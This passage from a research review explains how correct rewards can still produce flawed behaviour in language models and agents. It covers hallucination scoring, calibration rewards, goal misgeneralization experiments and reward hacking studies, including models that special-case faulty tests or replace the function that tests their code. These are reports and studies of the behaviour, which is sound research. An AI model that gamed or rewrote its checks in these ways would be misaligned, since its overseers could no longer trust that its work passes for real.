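blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates well beyond the models tested. The changes in learning speed were small, typically a few percent or less. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary. Dormant units, large weights and abnormal attention patterns often accompanied the decline, but none of them explained it in every model.

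*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter version at up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers' explanation is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn: longer pretraining makes the model more fragile, so an update of the same size destroys more of what it had learned.

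Neither study used reinforcement learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of one model that received identical rewards, which depended on the copy's own answers in only some cases. The copies whose answers determined their rewards later learned a new task faster. The rewards a model receives therefore do not alone determine how well it will learn from later ones.

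### Guessing when the model does not know

A reward cannot supply a fact that the model has no way to obtain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text.

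Later training can teach the model to admit ignorance. But as with the unanswerable mathematics problems, scoring a right answer 1 and everything else 0 discourages this, because guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

If a wrong answer instead costs L points and a refusal scores 0, an answer that is right with probability p earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if

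$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

Changing the penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's blog post about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show those results scored with different penalties.

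| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |

Telling a model the penalty for errors helps only partly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, stated the scoring rule in each question and tested four leading models of late 2025. The models refused more often when the penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question.

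### Was the 0/1 score correct?

Whether guessing is a failure under a correct reward depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the designer. If a program checks every answer and discards the wrong ones, as in theorem proving, a wrong guess is no worse than a refusal. The 0/1 score is then correct, and the model should guess.

If people will act on the answers, a wrong one is usually worse than none. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's ranking, which puts a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. By that standard, the 0/1 score is wrong even on the training data, because it gives refusals and errors the same 0. This flaw affects behaviour only because the model can't answer every question correctly, since a model that could would neither refuse nor make errors.

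A score that matches the designer's ranking can still be a poor training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) uses 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so that GRPO favours refusals over errors. Suppose a model starts out right on only 20% of questions but could learn to answer some of the others. Answering earns −0.6 on average, so training favours refusal before the model has learned to answer more of them. *KARL* (2026) reports such an "abstention trap" early in training with a fixed reward of this kind. Once the model refuses every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and give GRPO no further learning signal.

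### Rewarding accurate confidence

A more informative option is to have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets a reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, but −0.40 if it states 100%.

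Some other scores for confidence would spoil this. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct and is given with 50% confidence earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

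| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibrated reward barely reduced accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates its benefit, because the model trained on the 0/1 reward never practised stating its confidence. A separate network that learned to predict when that model was right reduced its calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. Most of the benefit is therefore available without changing the reward, but this requires running a second large model.

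### Telling inability from failure to learn

When a policy fails under a correct reward, a developer can fine-tune a copy of it on demonstrations of the desired behaviour and test it on new problems. If the copy succeeds, the network can represent the behaviour, and reinforcement learning failed to find or reinforce it. Schaul and colleagues' small policy, for instance, plateaued when trained with a policy gradient but not when the training data included the right actions. The test is more informative with a handful of demonstrations than with thousands, because thousands may teach the model an ability it did not have.

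If the copy fails, the network may be too small, or it may have lost plasticity. If a new network of the same size succeeds when trained on the same demonstrations, size was not the problem. Training a new large language model from scratch is too expensive for this test, but an earlier checkpoint can serve as a rough substitute.

Training on demonstrations is a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge, because learning some people's birthdays does not teach it anyone else's. A better test is to put the missing fact in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it had the skill but lacked the information.

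Some limits disappear when the model can write out intermediate steps. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time without first spelling out the word. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled it out letter by letter and found the single D. Counting letters in one step is difficult because tokens often contain several letters. But DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the network was large enough for the task.

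## Learning a different goal that earned the same reward

A policy can do well in every situation that training covers, and be scored correctly each time, yet still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. Suppose a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching some cheese, and during training the cheese is always in the top right corner. A policy that heads for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner make the same moves and earn the same rewards. If the cheese is then moved, the corner-seeking policy still navigates the maze skilfully but ends up at an empty corner, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

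### Two definitions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization for a policy that is trained on a reward R and then meets a changed environment. It occurs if the policy now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

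To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. One explanation treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function, and the other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior weight on each possible reward function or rule. Goal misgeneralization requires that a policy earn a low test reward and that its behavior be, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. In larger environments, the sums quickly require too much computation, and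 sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as pursuing that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

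Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task, but Langosco and colleagues' does not. Suppose a policy walks competently to the corner, but the images it receives are too coarse to show the cheese. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a lack of capability, because no brief tuning could make the policy find cheese it cannot see. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

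Both definitions exclude policies that stop working in new situations and errors of judgement such as those KataGo makes with rings of stones. Loss of competence can cause accidents, but a policy with the wrong goal can use all its skills to reach states the designer would never want.

### Why correct scores leave the goal open

If two reward functions agree on every rollout in training, training on either one leads to the same final policy. The training run therefore contains no information about which one the developer meant.

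Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights by finding weights that explain a customer's past choices. The customer, Alice, gives −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant sees two of her choices:

| Flight she chose | Flights she rejected |
|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 | One stop, night, cost 4; one stop, day, cost 8 |
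| Non-stop, night, cost 8 | One stop, night, cost 5; one stop, day, cost 7 |

The weights +1 for cost, −5 for a stop and +2 for night explain both choices as well as Alice's own weights do, because every flight she rejected had a stop. If she can choose between a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 8, her own weights give −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The assistant's weights give 4 and 10, so it books the more expensive night flight.

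The two goals do not have to agree in every training situation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level of a game distinguishing if some policy that perfectly pursues the unintended goal in that level does badly on the intended one. If a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible score by some amount ε. They prove that if α ≤ ε, a policy that fully pursues the unintended goal can be among the acceptable results. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, such a policy might average 0.99 in training, yet earn nothing after deployment if every level there is distinguishing.

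The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which goal a policy learns depends on its inductive bias (the tendency of a network and training algorithm to produce some solutions rather than others), what it learned earlier, and chance.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

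The agents missed the coin far less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it probably touched coins only by accident. Training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins everywhere.

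Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, and its value network learned a different substitute for the coin than its policy did. The value network gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the value network rated the position just in front of the wall highest, but the policy kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

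In another of their games, Keys and Chests, the unintended goal is a step towards the intended one. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display at the edge of the screen.

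### When the agent changes its own situation

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the environment by moving the coin. An agent can also change its environment itself, as in Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster. Shields earn no points, but when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone.

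Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and others on 200-step episodes, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. After that, the agents have often destroyed all the monsters. The agents trained on 25-step episodes still kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. They did eat some apples, so their preference for shields was not absolute. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the monster-free phase and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

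Another of their experiments has no separate test phase. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When no new trees could grow after the last one was cut down, the agent never recovered.

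### Following a misleading partner

The clearest unintended example comes from an agent that other researchers built to learn from a partner. In a three-dimensional world, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knows the order sometimes leads the way and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

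Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. The agent's observations included its own past rewards, so it had the information to detect the mistake. Training had never rewarded the agent for following itself, although an extra objective trained it to predict the partner's position.

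When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot. This loss of competence does little harm here, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent with the misleading partner navigated well and accumulated large penalties.

### When the right answer is always A

The same thing can happen in language model training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. In one version of the training data, the right answer was always option A. In a control version, its position varied. Every reward for an answer was correct in both versions. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answers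 in random positions.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. After the always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and answered about 26% of questions correctly, compared with 67% after the control training.

Some models could still do the mathematics but chose a wrong option. Asked how much more one juice box costs than another, the biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated 11 − 9 = 2, which was option D, but answered A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues measured how often this happened by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the solution and, separately, by using a language model as a judge.

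| Model | Number check, control | Number check, always A | Judge, control | Judge, always A | Judge, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

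The two checks disagree widely about the size of the effect, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, but both rise in the same models.

The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to answering A. Size alone does not explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B is larger than Qwen2.5-7B. It may be because a model that already solves nearly every problem has little to gain from the shortcut, though Mishra and colleagues did not test this. If a model is right 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers are entirely correct, and the correctness reward produces no GRPO update in those groups.

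The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after the control training. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the biased model picked killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This result comes from a single question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

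The last column of the table shows the results after 200 further training steps with the right answers in varying positions. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. A developer who looked only at mathematics scores could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had recovered.

The experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to learn because the correlation was perfect, and in two of the three training stages the model had to give its letter before reasoning or without reasoning at all. Still, a check of the training data and scores would have found no wrong labels or rewards.

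### Simple features and chance

Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn goals that are easier to learn than the intended one because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. For example, moving right is simpler than recognizing a coin. A policy must collect keys before it can open chests, so it practises collecting keys more often than opening chests. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who care about food and love.

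It is hard to predict which feature is simpler for a network. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They first noticed that shrinking the original images for the agent had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. In their version, which didn't have this flaw, agents still preferred the gem. But many preferred the line when it was green instead of red.

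The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green channel could also detect a green line, but not a red one. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change with just a different random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. The choice of channel explained much, but not all, of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

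Some random seeds produced behaviour that almost no others did. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a large model once cannot tell whether that model's behaviour is typical.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents trained on only one object, and others trained on one object and then a second. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

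Shape generally influenced behaviour more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Features of the first object stayed attractive after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive. In that case, the second object's new feature also became less attractive than it would have been without training on the first object.

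Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Let φ list an object's features as ones and zeros, and let the matrix S describe how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses features with one another. The value of the object is then v = φ · Sw, where w is a list of ten numbers that training adjusts. Without a distractor, training on an object stops changing w when the object's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If w₀ and v₀ are the numbers and the object's value before this stage, the result is

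$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-v_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\;S^{\top}\phi$$

Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the agent never confuses them, all values start at zero, and 1/τ is 2. Each stage then divides the missing value equally between the object's colour and its shape.

| Training | Value of red | Value of blue | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
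| Red diamond, then blue diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the agent already values diamonds when it first meets a red one, so there is less left to learn and red gets only half the value it would otherwise have. Blue keeps its full value even though the second stage never rewards it. Reversing the order swaps the values of red and blue.

The model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. In 87.7% of comparisons, excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Accuracy was 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 87.1%, while a version that used only the last stage got 77.3%. Earlier goals therefore matter much more than their order.

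The preference for shape seems to contradict the preference for colour in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The images and networks differed, so neither preference holds in general. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one seed per agent. Their method needs data from many similar agents, which developers of large language models rarely have.

### Varying the training situations

The most direct remedy is to include training situations where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. This worked in CoinRun when 2% of levels distinguished the goals, and in Monster Gridworld when episodes were longer. The share of such levels needed varied across three maze games by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, it was about 10% in two games and 1% in the third.

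It also requires someone to think of the right feature to vary. CoinRun's levels already varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin's position, which mattered most, stayed the same.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for the useful levels automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses there compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

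V is the expected reward under the intended goal. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;G(\pi;\theta)$$

In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the highest possible reward on every mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe which level it is in.

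In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training failed. The strongest method could also edit levels, and used a separate algorithm to compute the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Without that exact calculation, a program must estimate the best possible reward, for example from the best result the agent has achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely score highly by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary chose the wrong levels. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If some regret is unavoidable,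 the adversary can keep returning to the levels that cause it, and the policy stops improving on other levels. They propose a refined objective that lets learning continue.

Minimax regret also requires the reward to be correct over a much wider range of situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels the adversary seeks out, but a reward that was correct on the original training data may be wrong there.

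### Asking another model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to supervise the mouse in the maze. During training, the cheese lay somewhere in a region of the top right corner, and the size of this region varied between experiments. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4 examples of the mouse's behaviour and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 answered that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location.

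The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with this reward model replacing the original reward. In new mazes, it did better than a mouse trained with the original reward for seven region sizes and about equally well for three. It did not improve when the region was a single square, because the cheese was then always in the corner during the mouse's own training.

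GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%, but could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. This less accurate reward led to better generalization than the correct one, apparently because it penalized going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues discuss another option: training several models and asking a human whenever they disagree. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained would often disagree when choosing between a green line and a yellow gem, so this method could reveal the ambiguity. It would probably not help in CoinRun, where agents trained with different seeds all learned to run to the end.

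### Do these policies have goals?

One objection is that attributing goals to a system reads too much into its behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one could even describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and argues that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), doing so requires strong assumptions, such as perfectly optimal behaviour and perfect generalization to new environments.

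The experiments partly support this objection. The apparent preference for yellow was often sensitivity to one colour channel, and the CoinRun agent's policy moved towards different places from those its value network rated highly. Always answering A takes no skill, so "habit" describes it almost as well as "goal".

A goal is still a useful description if it predicts behaviour in situations not used to identify it. Brown and Young tested this by fitting a single score for each object to three quarters of an agent's choices. The scores predicted the direction of that agent's remaining choices 89.7% of the time, even though training had never rewarded consistency between unfamiliar objects. Likewise, "move right" predicted that the CoinRun agent would pass through the wall, while "move to the wall" did not. A description chosen from one test may not predict behaviour in others.

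### Shortcut learning and rare correlations

Another objection is that goal misgeneralization is ordinary shortcut learning under a new name. Image classifiers have long made such mistakes. Shah and colleagues mention one that recognized wolves by the snow in the background, because every training picture of a wolf contained snow. They also mention one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler.

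The cause is the same, and Shah and colleagues describe these classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. But the consequences differ when a system acts over many steps. A classifier that relies on snow mislabels a picture, whereas an agent pursuing the wrong goal can work around obstacles to reach it. This difference also affects the remedy, because making such an agent more competent in new situations may make the outcome worse.

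The evidence is weakest on how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show it, and Mishra and colleagues deliberately chose a strong correlation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization as one way models can become misaligned, but illustrates it with the coin example.

Outside such experiments, it is often hard to tell whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative regardless of harm, because nearly all its training questions were harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the reward was wrong.

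Some correlations arise without anyone designing them. The models that learned to stop saying "I don't know" were trained on mathematics data that contained only answerable questions, as such datasets usually do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a more general case, in which a model learns from always-correct labels to judge whether code is correct. The model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what label a human engineer would give. Both fit the training data perfectly and differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

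To estimate how often such correlations cause failures, Shah and colleagues suggest taking features that stayed fixed during training, changing them in tests, and measuring what fraction of them lead a model to pursue the wrong goal.

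## Rewarding correct answers reached by unwanted reasoning

A policy with a misgeneralized goal fails because new situations separate two goals that looked the same in training. Correct scores can also teach bad behaviour that appears on the same kind of problem the model trained on, for example when the model reaches a correct answer through reasoning its developers do not want.

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Because GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, rewarding a correct answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely, even if the automatic check covers only the answer.

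If a model considers cheating but then solves the problem honestly, a reward based only on the answer gives it full credit, without any penalty for having considered cheating. Over many rollouts, though, training discourages reasoning that lowers the score, so Wen and colleagues expect such rewards to favour sound reasoning.

### Reward as reinforcement

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner made the general argument that a reward's effect is to change the network. He objected to treating a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, and to assuming that a trained policy will try to maximize reward. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin, but does not automatically make the robot want the button pressed.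 On this view, a developer should ask what a reward will strengthen as well as whether it scores the outcome correctly.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he wrote that this is not true in general, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An update moves the parameters in whatever direction makes the sampled text more likely, which may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the text.

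### Training only on honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from data that contained no cheating answers. They used programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, i.e. recognizing a particular input and returning the output listed in the test. They counted any special-casing as cheating.

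They first instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept one honest answer where there was one, and removed any cheating answers they had kept by mistake, which left 146 examples. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction deleted, so each answer appeared to follow a neutral request. They call this change of prompt recontextualization.

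On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, fine-tuning on the same honest answers made it cheat less. The answers and their labels were identical in both cases, so deleting the instruction caused the difference.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on cheating answers with it. This is less striking than it sounds, because a model trained on cheating answers with the instruction can learn to cheat when told to, and may therefore cheat less under a neutral prompt.

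### How honest answers can teach cheating

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came with the answers. In one example, a faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct function. The model mentions a test case in half of the retained reasoning traces, states an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and points out that a test is wrong in 20%. Most traces are less suspicious than the example. The researchers sampled ten at random and judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

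Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in a share c of its attempts, cheats in a share r of those, and never cheats otherwise. Its cheating rate is then c × r. Training on these examples can raise c, because they contain a lot of reasoning about tests, while lowering r, because that reasoning always ends in an honest answer. To use invented numbers, if c rises from 10% to 40% and r falls from 30% to 15%, the cheating rate doubles from 3% to 6%. But if c falls from 90% to 70% and r falls from 80% to 40%, the cheating rate drops from 72% to 28%. The same data could therefore affect two models in opposite ways.

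Azarbal and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training. In every model, training without the instruction still led to more cheating than training with it.

These runs also address another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. Subliminal learning is not expected to carry over well between different base models. Recontextualization made a difference in all of these runs, so the visible content of the reasoning probably explains at least part of the result. Subliminal learning may also have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where recontextualization had the strongest effect.

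### How far the result goes

A language model judged which answers were honest, so some cheating could have remained in the data. Azarbal and colleagues read many of the examples themselves and removed two or three cheating answers that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. Mislabelled answers are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

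The selection of problems could also matter. One commenter suggested that filtering favours problems on which cheating is difficult, where a model can talk about cheating without doing it. Keeping only one answer per problem limits this bias, although filtering still removes any problem on which the model cheated in all ten answers.

More importantly, nobody trained a model on the answers without the reasoning. If cheating still rose in such a model, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. Another useful check would be to train a model on the reasoning with any mention of tests removed. Even if both experiments confirmed that the reasoning is responsible, they would show only that training on written thoughts about cheating can increase cheating. Turner's broader idea also covers computations inside the network that never appear in the text, which these experiments would not test.

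Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, and changed the prompt between generating those examples and training on them. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version.

### Discarding or penalizing cheating

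*Steering RL Training* provides a closer test of ordinary reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. An answer counted as cheating if it was wrong but passed the model's own version of the tests. The researchers then measured how often the trained models cheated when the loophole was available.

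| Training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 0% |
| Without the loophole | about 0% |
| With the loophole | 79% |
| With the loophole, all cheating answers discarded | 0.9% |
| With the loophole, all cheating answers penalized | about 0% |

Discarding every cheating answer removed all incorrect rewards for cheating, but cheating still increased gradually. The researchers attribute this to answers that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. These answers kept earning rewards, so replacing the function became more common.

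Discarding cheating answers can even make a habit like replacing the test function look useful. Suppose the model solves 50% of problems whether or not it replaces the function. When it does replace it, another 30% of its answers are wrong but pass the replaced tests, and the remaining 20% are wrong and fail. Discarding the wrong answers that pass leaves 50 correct answers out of 70, a success rate of 71%, so replacing the function appears better than leaving it alone. A penalty that cancels the reward for cheating counts those answers as failures, so the success rate is 50% either way.

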